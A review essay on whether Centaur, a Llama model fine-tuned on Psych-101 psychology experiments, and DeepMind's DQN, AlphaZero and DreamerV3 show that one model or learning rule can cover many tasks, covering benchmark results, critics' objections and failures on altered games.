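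| Test | Centaur | Llama without the new weights | Specialised cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three slot machines instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | None |

A score of 0.44 corresponds to a typical probability of about 64% for the person's actual response, compared with 57% for a score of 0.56. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the familiar experiments.

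The new story was for the two-step task. In the usual version, the participant picks one of two spaceships, each of which flies to its own planet 70% of the time and to the other planet otherwise. The participant then picks one of two aliens, who may give them treasure. The test replaced the spaceships with magic carpets, which did not appear in the training data. The training data also contained no experiments with exactly three slot machines and none on logical reasoning. Centaur also did well on six other kinds of experiment, including moral dilemmas and economic games.

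Binz and colleagues also used Centaur to predict response times. People take longer when a choice is more uncertain (Hick's law), so the team measured how evenly Centaur spread its probabilities over the options. This measure accounted for 87% of the variation in nearly 4 million response times, compared with 77% for the cognitive models. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) object in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* that the measure comes entirely from the predicted choices, so it provides no separate evidence about how long thinking takes.

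The training also made the network's internal activity better at predicting brain scans from people doing the two-step task. A separate statistical model had to translate that activity into a prediction for each brain region and participant. Orr, Cranford and colleagues suggest in *Not Even Wrong* (2025) that the match may only reflect the structure of the task, which both a brain and a network have to represent. Stocco's test was more demanding in this respect because it assigned each region a function in advance.

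### How strong were the specialised models?

Centaur outperformed specialised cognitive models partly because Binz and colleagues fitted each of those models with one set of parameters for all participants. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, point out that this puts the models at a disadvantage, because researchers usually fit them to each person separately. Centaur can pick up a person's habits from the earlier choices in its input text. If someone keeps choosing the same slot machine, Centaur can predict that they will choose it again, while a cognitive model still uses the learning rate fitted to the whole group.

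Some of the comparison models were barely theories. The supplement to *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* shows that the one for digit memory learned only how often people give each response when a particular response is correct. It had no memory limit, so it could not predict that longer lists cause more mistakes. Orr and colleagues add that none of the comparison models was built in a cognitive architecture, although researchers have spent decades building such models for many tasks.

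The comparison on three slot machines had a different weakness. Binz and colleagues took the cognitive model's parameters from an experiment with two machines and did not refit them. The model scored 0.98, close to the 1.10 that random guessing among three options would get. The specialised model's poor transfer is a fair point in favour of a general one, but the result does not show that Centaur would beat a specialist designed for three machines.

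### Letting Centaur make its own choices

All these scores measure how well a model predicts one response at a time, given the person's real earlier choices. Namazova and colleagues explain why this can mislead. A person might stick with one slot machine until its payoffs drop, then switch to the other. A model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice will be wrong only at the switch. But if it has to make the choices itself, it will never switch, so it has missed the learning the experiment was about.

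Binz and colleagues had recognised this problem and let Centaur run on its own choices in three experiments. On the horizon task, which measures how people explore two slot machines, it earned an average of 54.1 points, close to the human average of 52.8. On the two-step task, the mixture of strategies across its runs was the same as the mixture across people. In the third, which involved guessing how others would play economic games, Centaur was right about human players 64% of the time but about artificial ones only 35%. The people in the original study had also found the artificial players harder to predict.

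Namazova and colleagues got worse results. In one test, the better of two slot machines paid off 80% of the time for 50 trials, and then the machines swapped payoffs. In some runs, Centaur kept choosing the machine that had been better, while in others it seemed to switch at random. Llama adapted in a more human way than Centaur when making its own choices, even though it was worse at predicting choices. However, the reference data for this test came from a simple simulated learner, not from people.

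Namazova and colleagues disagree most sharply with the *Nature* paper on the horizon task, for which they used human data. People explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one, because they have more chances to use what they learn. Centaur showed no such difference in their tests. Both reports could be accurate, since the *Nature* paper compared total points and a general measure of exploration, while Namazova and colleagues looked at how choices changed with the number remaining. But the task was designed to reveal the effect of that number, so a model of the mind ought to reproduce it.

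Centaur also did poorly on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in its training data. Participants have to work out from feedback whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number, and the rule changes without warning. Centaur was much more likely than people to stick to the old rule after it had changed, and to lose track of the correct one.

### 256 digits and one millisecond

The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers looked for behaviour in Centaur that no person could show. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025) argue that Centaur never faced severe tests and lacks the most basic limits of human thought. Centaur had predicted people's performance on a digit-memory task better than a competing model. Bowers (2025) reported that when the length of the list was varied, Centaur sometimes repeated 256 digits without an error, while people usually manage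 about seven. It could also respond accurately in one millisecond when asked to, far faster than a signal can travel from a person's eye to the hand.

The digit result is the more serious of the two. A limited short-term memory is among the best-established facts in psychology, and varying the length of the list is the obvious way to test for it. A language model need not show this limit, because the whole list stays available to it in the text. Centaur produced the one-millisecond figure as text, and no participant could have obeyed the request, but the response still illustrates that nothing in the model ties its behaviour to the time mental processes take.

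Other critics asked whether Centaur uses the instructions that define each task. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu removed crucial information from the instructions, and Centaur still predicted choices much better than the cognitive models. *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025) tested larger changes on the four tasks where Centaur had performed best. With the instructions deleted, or replaced by an order to always output the letter J, Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks. When only the sequence of choices was left, it beat them on two. Centaur did better with the real instructions than in any of these conditions, so the instructions had at least some effect on its predictions.

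The order to output J is weak evidence that Centaur fails to understand instructions. The text that followed described a participant who was clearly not pressing J every time, and Centaur's job was to predict that participant. The bare sequences of choices are stronger evidence because they contained no options or payoffs, so Centaur must have used patterns such as a tendency to repeat or alternate. Those patterns may be real features of human behaviour, but a model can use them without representing the task people were trying to solve.

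### Centaur on Newell's criteria

In the supplement to *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz and colleagues graded Centaur on Newell's criteria and called it the first model to satisfy most of them. They counted nine as met, one as undecided and two as not met. Orr and colleagues regraded Centaur twice, once as the underlying system, which can still be trained on new data, and once as the finished product, whose weights no longer change.

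| Newell's criterion | Binz and colleagues | Orr and colleagues: trainable system | Orr and colleagues: frozen product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost arbitrary function of the environment | Yes | Yes | No |
| Real time | Yes | Not applicable | Unspecified |
| Adaptive behaviour | Yes | Not applicable | Unspecified |
| Vast knowledge | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Errors and the unexpected | Yes | Yes | Yes, but hard to judge |
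| Integrating knowledge | Yes | Maybe | Maybe |
| Natural language | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sense of self | Undecided | No | No |
| Learning | Yes | Yes | No, in the usual sense |
| Development | No | Unknown | Unknown |
| Evolution | No | Unknown | Unknown |
| Realisable in the brain | Yes | Unknown | No |

On this grading, the trainable system clearly meets five criteria and the frozen product three, so neither meets a majority. Distinguishing the two matters most for learning and flexibility. The learning rule is flexible because training can make a network of this kind approximate almost any function, but the finished Centaur has only the abilities its training left it with.

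Orr and colleagues may be too strict about learning. Centaur changes its predictions as payoffs accumulate in the text, and in a one-hour experiment this may be the kind of learning that matters. But Centaur retains nothing after the session ends, whereas a person who came back the next day would remember the task.

The objection is stronger for real time. Binz and colleagues reported that Centaur takes about 30 minutes to simulate a typical two-step experiment, while a person needs about 20, and they expected to close the gap. A faster computer would close it, but we would learn nothing about the mind from that. ACT-R earned its high grade because it specifies how long each step takes, and experiments can prove it wrong.

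The critics also have a stake, since Orr's co-authors include Lebiere and Stocco, who have spent years on the architectures that Centaur might replace. Two groups of experts can also disagree about the same network on eight or nine of 12 criteria, which suggests that the questions from 2003 still leave much to the grader's judgment.

### LAPITHS: a similar fit without the training

Da Pelo and colleagues tested whether a close fit to human choices requires a model trained on human choices. They gave five general language models information about how rewards worked in the two-step task, using a program that looks up relevant material and adds it to the model's input. None of the five was trained on Psych-101 for this purpose. The best, built on Llama 4 Maverick, scored 0.54, where lower is better. The others scored between 0.55 and 0.58, compared with 0.51 for Centaur and 0.61 for the cognitive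 model.

These numbers are not strictly comparable. Centaur's score comes from the exact probabilities the network calculates, while Da Pelo and colleagues asked each model for 150 answers per decision and counted how many matched the human one. The added material also included reward information for the current trial, which participants do not have when they choose. After the team removed this information, the two retested models' scores rose to 0.67 and 0.69, compared with 0.69 for tossing a coin. The good fit therefore depended heavily on the reward information.

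The study shows that a score near Centaur's can come from something that nobody would propose as a theory of how people choose. It covers only one of Centaur's many tasks, so it does not explain Centaur's breadth. Da Pelo and colleagues also checked Centaur against four mechanisms that researchers believe people use in the two-step task. They credited it only with keeping information available between the first choice and the reward. It had no human-sized limit on memory, did not adjust stored values after each reward, and did not explicitly calculate where each spaceship was likely to go.

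### Prediction and explanation

Binz and colleagues end their paper by saying that the next step is to translate Centaur into a unified theory, so they do not claim to have one already. When the paper appeared, Binz said that the model "needs to be externally validated by the research community" (Whalen, *Groundbreaking New AI Trained on Psychology Studies Can Predict Human Behavior*). The dispute is about whether Centaur can be translated into such a theory.

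Orr and colleagues think Centaur is not a unified theory of cognition, because it proposes no mechanisms. A theory like ACT-R rules out some behaviour, such as people finding a fact easier to recall the longer they go without using it. If such people existed, Centaur's developers could add their data to the training set, and the resulting network would probably predict their behaviour well. If Centaur had predicted behaviour badly, it would also be hard to tell whether the fault lay in the data, the training method or any of its 70 billion weights, none of which is an assumption about the mind.

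They also count about 7,000 weights for every choice in the training data. This overstates the problem, because Binz and colleagues trained only about ten weights per choice, and the network's success with new participants and new tasks shows that it did more than memorise. The critics also argue that Centaur's generality is an illusion because it performs only one task, predicting the next piece of text. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) similarly describes every Centaur experiment as one repeated operation, in which the network adds an output to a growing text. By that standard, people also perform only one task, moving muscles. A better reason for doubt is that people converted the 160 different experiments into the same kind of text, which mostly removed faces, sounds and time pressure.

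The best case for Centaur as an aid to theory is an example in the *Nature* paper. Participants had to choose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. Binz and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-R1 to explain the choices. Its explanation was that participants picked the product with more positive ratings and, in a tie, followed the most reliable expert. The team turned this into a formula, which fitted the choices better than the three strategies in the original study but much worse than Centaur. They then examined the choices that Centaur predicted and the formula got wrong, and found that people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. When the team replaced the strict rule with a weighted mixture of counting positive ratings and following the most reliable expert, the new formula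 fitted as well as Centaur.

The new formula is an explanation because it states how people weigh the ratings and another experiment could refute it. Centaur helped by showing that the missed choices were predictable. But the formula covers only one task, and Newell wanted psychology to stop using a separate formula for each task. Milena Rmus, who worked on Centaur, later led GeCCo, a project in which language models write readable cognitive models as program code. According to *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026), these models matched or beat both Centaur and the best handmade ones. Their readability addresses the complaint about opacity, but someone would still have to find the mechanisms that the separate programs share.

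A unified theory should also predict connections between tasks. If mental arithmetic and chess use the same memory, a person with a poor memory should have related difficulties in both. Psych-101 scores alone cannot show whether a model captures such connections, since a network could store 160 unrelated sets of regularities and still do well on every experiment. *Cross-Centaur* (2026) addresses this by training a language model to predict a person's choices in one task from the same person's behaviour in another. This is closer to what Newell had in mind, although a successful prediction would not show which mechanism the two tasks share.

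A unified theory must be able to predict behaviour across many tasks, but this ability alone does not make a model a unified theory. Centaur is good evidence that one trained network can hold a wide range of knowledge about human choices, but poor evidence about the fixed architecture of the human mind. Stocco's connectivity test and ACT-R's timing predictions are more informative about that architecture, although their range is narrower.

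Human-likeness also has to be measured separately from competence. A system that can repeat 256 digits is a less accurate model of a person because its memory exceeds human ability. An air-traffic control program that reproduced every human lapse would model people very well but would be dangerous to use. Human-likeness can even change within one network while competence stays about the same. Training Llama on Psych-101 made its choices much more like people's but barely changed its results on standard machine-learning benchmarks.

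## DQN and AlphaZero: one learning rule, trained separately on each game

DeepMind built DQN (2015) and AlphaZero (2017) to play well rather than to think like people. Newer systems have overtaken both, but DQN and AlphaZero are still the two results people cite most often for the single-algorithm claim. Both fit the reading that the single algorithm is a learning rule, because DeepMind trained a new network from scratch for each game.

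### The Arcade Learning Environment

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) turned dozens of games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977, into a test of general competence. In every game, the agent receives the screen as a grid of 160 by 210 pixels and responds with one of 18 joystick actions. Its reward is the change in the score.

They wanted tasks that were varied, interesting and designed by somebody else, since researchers who invent their own tests may favour their own methods. They also proposed that researchers tune a method on a few games and then test it once on the rest. The separate test mattered for one of their own methods, which did reasonably well on the five games used for tuning but far worse on new ones. Their learning programs beat simple baselines, such as pressing buttons at random, on 40 of 55 games, but no single method did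 well on all of them.

### How DQN learns

DQN's network takes in four recent screens, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels and converted to greyscale. It needs several because a single screen does not show which way a ball is moving. The first layers are convolutional, which means they detect the same small patterns everywhere in the image, so the network does not have to learn separately what a ball looks like in each part of the screen.

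The output is one number for each available action, called its Q-value. The Q-value, written Q(s, a), estimates the total discounted reward that will follow if the agent takes action a in state s and plays as well as possible from then on. An agent with accurate Q-values only has to pick the action with the highest one. During training, DQN also chooses some actions at random to find out what they lead to. At first all its actions are random, and the random share falls to 10% over the first million frames.

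The learning rule is a form of temporal-difference learning that estimates the value of actions as well as situations. When action a brings reward r and leads to state s′, DQN calculates a target from the reward and the best Q-value available in s′. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is the squared difference between this target and the current estimate:

L = [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]²

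Suppose the agent breaks a brick and gets a reward of 1. The discount factor γ is 0.99, the highest Q-value on the next screen is 5, and the network's estimate for the action the agent took was 4. The target is 1 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.95, so the error is 1.95 and the squared-error loss is about 3.80. Training then changes the weights slightly so that the estimate moves from 4 towards 5.95. As a precaution, DQN caps the error at 1 when calculating the size of this change.

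This rule, called Q-learning, was more than twenty years old in 2015, but it tended to become unstable when a neural network stored the values. Mnih and colleagues stabilised it with two additions.

The first was experience replay, in which DQN stores its last million experiences and draws 32 of them at random for each update. Without replay, it would learn from long runs of almost identical screens. Its current behaviour would also skew its training, since a network that came to favour moving left would train mostly on examples from the left side of the screen. Replay mixes in older, more varied examples and lets the agent learn from each one more than once.

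The other addition was a target network, an older copy of the network used to calculate the Q-values in the target. If the current network calculated them instead, raising the estimate for one screen would usually raise the estimates for the similar next screen, and therefore the target. The estimate and target could then keep raising each other without limit. To prevent this, DQN leaves the copy unchanged for a set number of updates before replacing it with the current network.

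Mnih and colleagues tested how much each part mattered by removing it. They trained agents with and without replay and with and without the target network, in every combination and at three learning rates. On five games they also replaced the deep convolutional network with a single linear layer. Scores fell in each case, and *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) described the loss without replay as severe. Replay, the target network and the convolutional network are not specific to any one game.

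### What DQN achieved

A thousand points may be a triumph in one Atari game and a poor result in another. Mnih and colleagues therefore used a human-normalised score:

100% × (agent's score − random score) / (human's score − random score)

If random play earns 200 points, the human 1,200 and the agent 950, the agent's normalised score is 750/1,000, or 75%. Mnih and colleagues counted scores of 75% or higher as human-level.

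The normalised score depends heavily on which human is used as the reference. In tests by Bellemare and colleagues on the submarine game Seaquest, random play scored 108, a beginner scored 156, and a simple learning program scored 665. Measured against that beginner, the program's normalised score would be about 1,160%. Mnih and colleagues set a harder standard by using a professional games tester.

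Using the same settings for every game, DQN beat the best earlier learning programs on 43 of the 49 games and scored above 75% of the human level on 29. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, it learned to dig a tunnel through the side of the wall so that the ball would destroy bricks from behind.

DQN did worst on Montezuma's Revenge, an adventure game in which a player must make a long series of correct moves before scoring any points. An agent that explores by pressing buttons at random almost never reaches the first reward, and until it does, it has nothing to learn from. So although DQN uses the same learning rule in every game, the rule works only in games where random play sometimes earns points.

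Scores vary enormously between games, which makes it hard to find one learning rate that suits them all. To use the same settings for every game, DQN recorded every gain during training as +1 and every loss as −1. This removed the difference between large and small rewards, although the final test counted the real points.

In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), Machado, Bellemare and colleagues objected to two aspects of how Mnih and colleagues had trained and tested DQN. During training, DQN treated each lost life as the end of a game, which uses information that a fully general agent would not have. The published scores also came from the best version of each network found during training, which favours lucky results and hides any later collapse.

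A more basic worry was that Atari games contain almost no randomness, so an agent could succeed by memorising a sequence of button presses. To test this, Machado and colleagues used the Brute, a program that does little more than repeat the best sequence it has found. In earlier tests it had beaten the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games. They then added "sticky actions", which gave the game a 25% chance at each step of repeating the agent's previous action instead of its new one. The Brute's average score on Space Invaders fell from 1,432 to 148, while DQN's barely changed, from 673 to 687. DQN held up similarly on the four other games in the comparison, so it must have learned to respond to what was on the screen.

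DQN is good evidence that one learning rule can produce skill at many Atari games, but it provides no evidence that one trained network can have all those skills, because a separate network was trained for each game.

### AlphaZero: self-play and search

AlphaZero plays chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which players can return captured pieces to the board. It is a successor to AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo learned partly from human games, but AlphaZero starts with random moves and learns only by playing against itself.

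AlphaZero's network takes a board position and produces two outputs. The policy, p, gives a probability to each move, and the value, v, predicts the result on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. AlphaZero combines the network with Monte Carlo tree search, which looks ahead by exploring many possible continuations. Training repeats the following loop.

1. From the current position, AlphaZero simulates 800 lines of play. It favours moves that the network considers likely and that have led to good positions, but also moves it has seldom tried.
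2. It counts how often the search chose each move. These counts become a new set of probabilities, π, which are usually better than the network's first guess because they take the consequences into account.
3. It picks a move using π and continues in the same way for both sides until the game ends with a result z, which is −1, 0 or +1.
4. It trains the network to bring p closer to π and v closer to z. The improved network then guides the search in later games.

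The loss combines both aims:

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The last term discourages very large weights. Suppose the network gives a knight move a probability of 40% and a pawn move 60%, but the search tries the knight move 600 times and the pawn move 200 times. Then π is 75% for the knight and 25% for the pawn, and the middle term is about 0.81. It would fall to 0.56 if the network's probabilities matched π. If the network predicted an outcome of 0.2 and the player won, the first term would be (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64.

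The network can therefore learn from the search, which always chooses somewhat better moves than the network alone and improves as the network does, so AlphaZero needs no human examples of good moves.

### AlphaZero's results and settings

Silver, Hubert and colleagues, in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, published the full results in *Science* in 2018.

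| Game | Opponent | AlphaZero's result | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish, a 2016 computer champion | 155 wins, 839 draws and 6 losses | 9 hours |
| Shogi | Elmo, a 2017 computer champion | Won 91.2% of games | 12 hours |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero, its predecessor | Won 61% of games | 13 days |

AlphaZero examined about 60,000 chess positions per second, compared with 60 million for Stockfish, and still won when it had a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. Its advantage came from being better at selecting which positions to examine.

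The training times are short only because DeepMind used so many chips. It generated the games on 5,000 TPUs, Google's specialised chips for neural networks, and trained the network on 16 newer ones. Nine hours on 5,000 chips is equivalent to more than five years on one chip. For the match games, AlphaZero ran on a single machine with four TPUs.

Silver and colleagues used the same network design and nearly all the same hyperparameters for the three games. They list two exceptions, the schedule for lowering the learning rate and the amount of random noise that makes the program explore. They set the noise by a simple rule based on the typical number of legal moves. An earlier version of the paper, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), describes how the format of the inputs and outputs also had to fit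 each game.

| Setting | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board-sized grids of numbers that describe a position | 119 | 362 | 17 |
| Moves the network can express | 4,672 | 11,259 | 362 |
| Noise setting (lower for games with more legal moves) | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.03 |

People worked out these formats from the rules but did not have to say what makes a position good. Stockfish, by contrast, relied on human judgements about things like pawn structure and king safety.

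AlphaZero was also more general than its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero. The rules of Go stay the same when the board is rotated or reflected, so AlphaGo Zero turned each position into eight training examples. This does not work in chess, where pawns move only forwards, so DeepMind removed it from the shared algorithm. Even without it, AlphaZero beat AlphaGo Zero at Go.

In *AlphaZero*, DeepMind's public announcement of the program, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) called it "a single system" and said that it showed what "a single algorithm" could learn. "A single algorithm" is more accurate, because the network trained on chess could not play shogi. AlphaZero is strong evidence that one learning rule works for three board games but, like DQN, it provides no evidence that one trained network can play several games.

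### How much did the programmers build in?

DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero as learning "tabula rasa", from a blank slate. The psychologist Gary Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, objected that its programmers had built a great deal into it. He describes the cognition of any agent, human or artificial, as a function of the algorithms it starts with, the ways it can represent information, its initial knowledge, and its experience. A true blank slate would have almost nothing except experience.

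AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero started with tree search, convolutional layers, the board layout and the complete rules, none of which they learned from experience. Marcus thinks people probably learn to look ahead in games, and they certainly are not born knowing the rules of Go. In his view, the success of these programs illustrates the value of building in the right structure.

He considers DQN closer to a blank slate than AlphaZero, because it had no game rules, no search and no game-specific representation beyond the screen, the score and the joystick actions. He suspects that DQN would have failed at Go, which suggests to him that AlphaZero owed part of its strength to its extra structure. But he had no test result to confirm this, and he acknowledges that nobody had systematically studied which built-in knowledge helps across many kinds of problem. The DQN experiment with a linear layer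 does not isolate the effect of built-in convolutions either, because it also removed the network's depth.

Marcus is right about the phrase "tabula rasa", but the single-algorithm claim does not require a blank slate. As he points out, the no-free-lunch results imply that every successful learner must favour some patterns over others. The claim depends on whether people have to build in something new for each task. AlphaZero used the same search and convolutions in all three games, even though the network design suited Go better than chess, where a queen can cross the whole board in one move. However, a programmer had to encode the rules of each game. A human beginner also gets the rules from someone else, but can learn them from a short explanation. MuZero, a later DeepMind program, learned to plan without being given the rules.

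His point about scope is harder to answer. Chess, shogi and Go are all two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, nothing is hidden and chance plays no part. AlphaZero's success in all three suggests that its method would work in similar games, but is much weaker evidence that it would work in poker, where players hide their cards, or Diplomacy, where they have to form alliances. DeepMind also used different methods for Atari and for board games, so DQN and AlphaZero are two algorithms, each general within its own family of games.

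### How much experience did they need?

DQN trained on 38 days of play for each game, about 450 times the human tester's two hours of practice. The total for all 49 games was about five years of play. AlphaZero played 44 million training games of chess, which would take a person about 5,000 years at one game an hour without stopping.

Kumaran and Hassabis partly defend DQN by arguing that people learn Breakout quickly because they already know how a ball bounces off a wall, while DQN had to learn this from the pixels. Two hours therefore understates the human tester's experience, which also includes a lifetime of seeing and handling objects. Bellemare and colleagues had given a similar warning about comparisons with human scores.

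However, the same defence exposes a weakness of training separately on each game. People bring what they have learned elsewhere to a new game, but DQN could not. It had to learn how a ball bounces in Breakout and then learn it again in Pong, another game of hitting a ball with a paddle. A faster learning rule would shorten the training on each game, but DQN would still have to relearn the same things unless it could carry knowledge over from one task to the next.

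Another defence is that simulated experience is quick to generate. The Arcade Learning Environment can run at up to 6,000 frames per second, a hundred times normal speed, so the emulator can produce DQN's 38 days of play in about nine hours, not counting the time the network needs to learn from it. AlphaZero could play millions of games because a computer can apply the rules of chess perfectly and almost instantly. This defence works for any task with a fast and accurate simulator, but it does not help much in a hospital or on a busy road, where practice happens at normal speed and mistakes can hurt people. The two results show that one learning rule can work when experience is plentiful, but not how well it would do with much less.

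### Failures on altered games

An agent that has learned Breakout should still be able to play after someone moves the paddle up by a few pixels. Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017), in *Schema Networks*, tested this with A3C, a successor to DQN. They trained it on the standard game, then tested it on altered versions without further training. In one, a wall stood in the middle of the screen. In another, the target bricks reappeared in a new place after each hit. In the last, there were no bricks and the player had to keep three balls in the air.

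They compared A3C with their own system, the Schema Network, which learns cause-and-effect rules about objects and uses them to plan. The table gives average scores per game.

| Altered game | A3C, screen only | A3C, screen and object information | Schema Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle slightly higher | 0.6 | 11.1 | 41.4 |
| Wall in the middle | 9.6 | 8.0 | 35.2 |
| Moving target | 6.8 | 6.9 | 21.4 |
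| Three balls | −39.4 | −17.5 | −0.1 |

This experiment tested A3C, not DQN, though people often cite it against DQN. It was a weak test even of A3C, which trained on only 200,000 frames, a thousandth of what DQN received for each game. Kansky and colleagues also do not report how well A3C played the standard game after that training, so the table cannot show how much skill it lost. The Schema Network had the advantage of being designed around objects, and it relied on a separate system to find them on the screen.

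Later tests used better-trained agents. *Generalization and Regularization in DQN* (2018) trained DQN on the default version of four Atari games for 50 million frames, then tested it on other versions built into the original games, such as Freeway with faster cars or more of them. DQN did not transfer well, but many of these versions are harder, so a person's score might fall too.

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, avoided this problem by making games easier. They used HackAtari, a tool that edits the console's memory to change a game while it runs. One change stops all the cars in Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road. Another removes the monkeys and falling coconuts from Kangaroo. After training each agent for 200 million frames on the original games, they tested DQN and a range of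 later agents on about 30 variations of 17 games. Overall, every type of agent performed significantly worse on the variations.

In Pong, for example, the computer opponent moves its paddle to follow the ball, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's height. Agents learn to use the opponent's paddle to work out where to move their own. If the opponent stands still after hitting the ball, the game should be no harder, but these agents start to miss. Normal play would not reveal the problem. A common method for highlighting the parts of the screen that influence a network doesn't reveal it either, because it marks the ball and both paddles, as if the agent were watching the game the way a person does.

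Blüml and colleagues also recruited 128 people, each of whom practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 and then played an altered version. They report that people adapted far better than the agents did.

IMPALA, which had a more elaborate network than the other agents, still scored above the expert human level on average in the altered games. Agents that represent the screen as objects lost the least performance, about 20%. Changing the network or the way the agent represents the game made more difference than changing the learning algorithm, so part of the weakness may lie in the network design that most of these agents inherited from DQN.

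Defenders of the single-algorithm claim can reply that all these tests freeze the network. Engineers could rerun the same learning rule on the altered game and would probably get a network that plays it well. Blüml and colleagues similarly distinguish designing one algorithm that works on many tasks from producing agents that can cope with changes to a task they have learned, and their results concern the agents. DeepMind had conceded in its announcement of AlphaZero that AI systems often fail on "even slightly modified tasks".

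The reply is consistent with reading DQN as one learning rule for many games, but it means that DQN's human-level scores on 29 games may show only that it learned to win under one set of conditions. In Pong, for example, the score doesn't show whether an agent can follow the ball or returns it by watching its opponent. Retraining after every change is easy in an Atari emulator, but a delivery robot would have to start learning again whenever someone moved the furniture.

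## Later tests of one learning rule across different kinds of task

DeepMind had used DQN for Atari and AlphaZero for board games, but its later program MuZero covered both. MuZero learns a model of the game and searches inside it, so it can plan ahead without being given the rules. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the model predicts only the rewards, values and good moves needed for planning, rather than every detail of the screen. Agent57, which DeepMind introduced in 2020, dealt with games in which rewards are rare, such as Montezuma's Revenge. It adds a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations and learns when to explore and when to play for points. It was the first program to beat the human reference score on all 57 games in the standard Atari set. Both programs still trained a new network for each game and picked from a fixed list of actions.

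A robot arm's controller has to choose an exact force for each joint instead of picking from a list of actions, and its input may be joint angles instead of pictures. Researchers usually handled such differences by switching algorithms. In *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues (2025) compared the usual settings of Rainbow, a descendant of DQN for Atari, with those of TD3, a common method for simulated robots. TD3's learning rate is 16 times as high, it learns from 100 experiences at a time instead of 32, and its target network follows changes in the current network about 40 times faster. A single learning rule has to work on both kinds of task without an engineer changing the settings.

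### DreamerV3: practice in imagination

In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) tested one algorithm, DreamerV3, on more than 150 tasks. The tasks have image or numerical inputs, discrete or continuous actions, and rewards that range from frequent to very rare. DreamerV3 trains three networks at the same time: a world model that predicts what will happen, a critic that estimates how much reward will follow, and an actor that chooses actions.

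The world model learns from stored experience.

1. An encoder compresses each image or set of sensor readings into a short code.
2. A sequence model, which keeps a running memory of earlier codes and actions, predicts the next code before the encoder has processed the next image.
3. Other parts of the model use the code and the memory to predict the reward, predict whether the episode will continue, and reconstruct the original image.
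4. Training reduces the errors in all these predictions.

The actor and critic then train inside the world model. Each run starts from a real moment in the stored experience. The actor picks an action, the world model predicts the next code and reward, and this repeats for up to 16 steps. The critic estimates the reward that would come after the last step. Training makes the actor more likely to repeat actions that turned out better than the critic's estimate. Dreamer can therefore train on many more moves than it makes in the real environment. When it acts in the real environment, it uses the actor's choice directly, whereas AlphaZero and MuZero search ahead.

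World models were not new, but earlier ones needed different settings for different tasks. One reason is that the size of the numbers varies so much. A network that learns from a target of 1,000 makes much larger corrections than one that learns from a target of 1, so a learning rate that suits one will be wrong for the other. DQN avoided this by recording every gain as +1. Dreamer instead compresses large numbers with a function called symlog:

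symlog(x) = sign(x) × ln(|x| + 1)

Suppose two robots have sensors that read 1 and 1,000, and an untrained network predicts 0 for both. With an ordinary squared error, the correction for the second robot is 1,000 times as large as for the first. Symlog turns the readings into 0.69 and 6.91, so the correction is about ten times as large. Numbers close to zero hardly change (0.01 becomes 0.00995), and negative numbers keep their sign. The inverse function turns 6.91 back into about 1,000, so the network can still predict the original value.

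For rewards and long-term values, Dreamer goes further and predicts probabilities for a fixed set of values, which are close together near zero and more widely spaced as they grow. If two neighbouring values were 10 and 20, a target of 13 would be represented as 70% for 10 and 30% for 20. The size of the correction then depends only on how wrong the probabilities are, however large the rewards.

Dreamer also encourages exploration by giving the actor a small bonus for varying its actions. To keep that bonus in proportion, it divides large returns (total future rewards) by their typical range but leaves small ones alone. Enlarging small returns could amplify random noise until it outweighed the bonus in tasks where reward is rare. The amount of detail a world model should keep also depends on the task, since most of a three-dimensional scene may be irrelevant, while in Pong a few pixels show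 where the ball is. Earlier world models simplified their codes using a penalty whose strength had to be set by hand. Dreamer applies a weak penalty and removes it whenever the codes are already predictable enough.

### Dreamer's results

Hafner and colleagues compared Dreamer with the best published methods for each benchmark, many of them tuned for that benchmark. They also compared it with PPO, a widely used general method, which they ran with the same hyperparameters on every benchmark.

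| Benchmark | What it tests | Experience allowed | Dreamer's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari | 57 games | 200 million frames | Beat MuZero and Rainbow |
| Atari100k | 26 games with little practice | 400,000 frames, or 2 hours | Beat all but EfficientZero, whose set-up differed |
| ProcGen | 16 games with randomly generated levels | 50 million frames | Beat tuned specialists |
| DMLab | 30 tasks in three-dimensional spaces | 100 million frames | Beat specialists that had ten times as much experience |
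| Robot control from sensor readings | 20 simulated tasks | 1 million steps | Matched the best |
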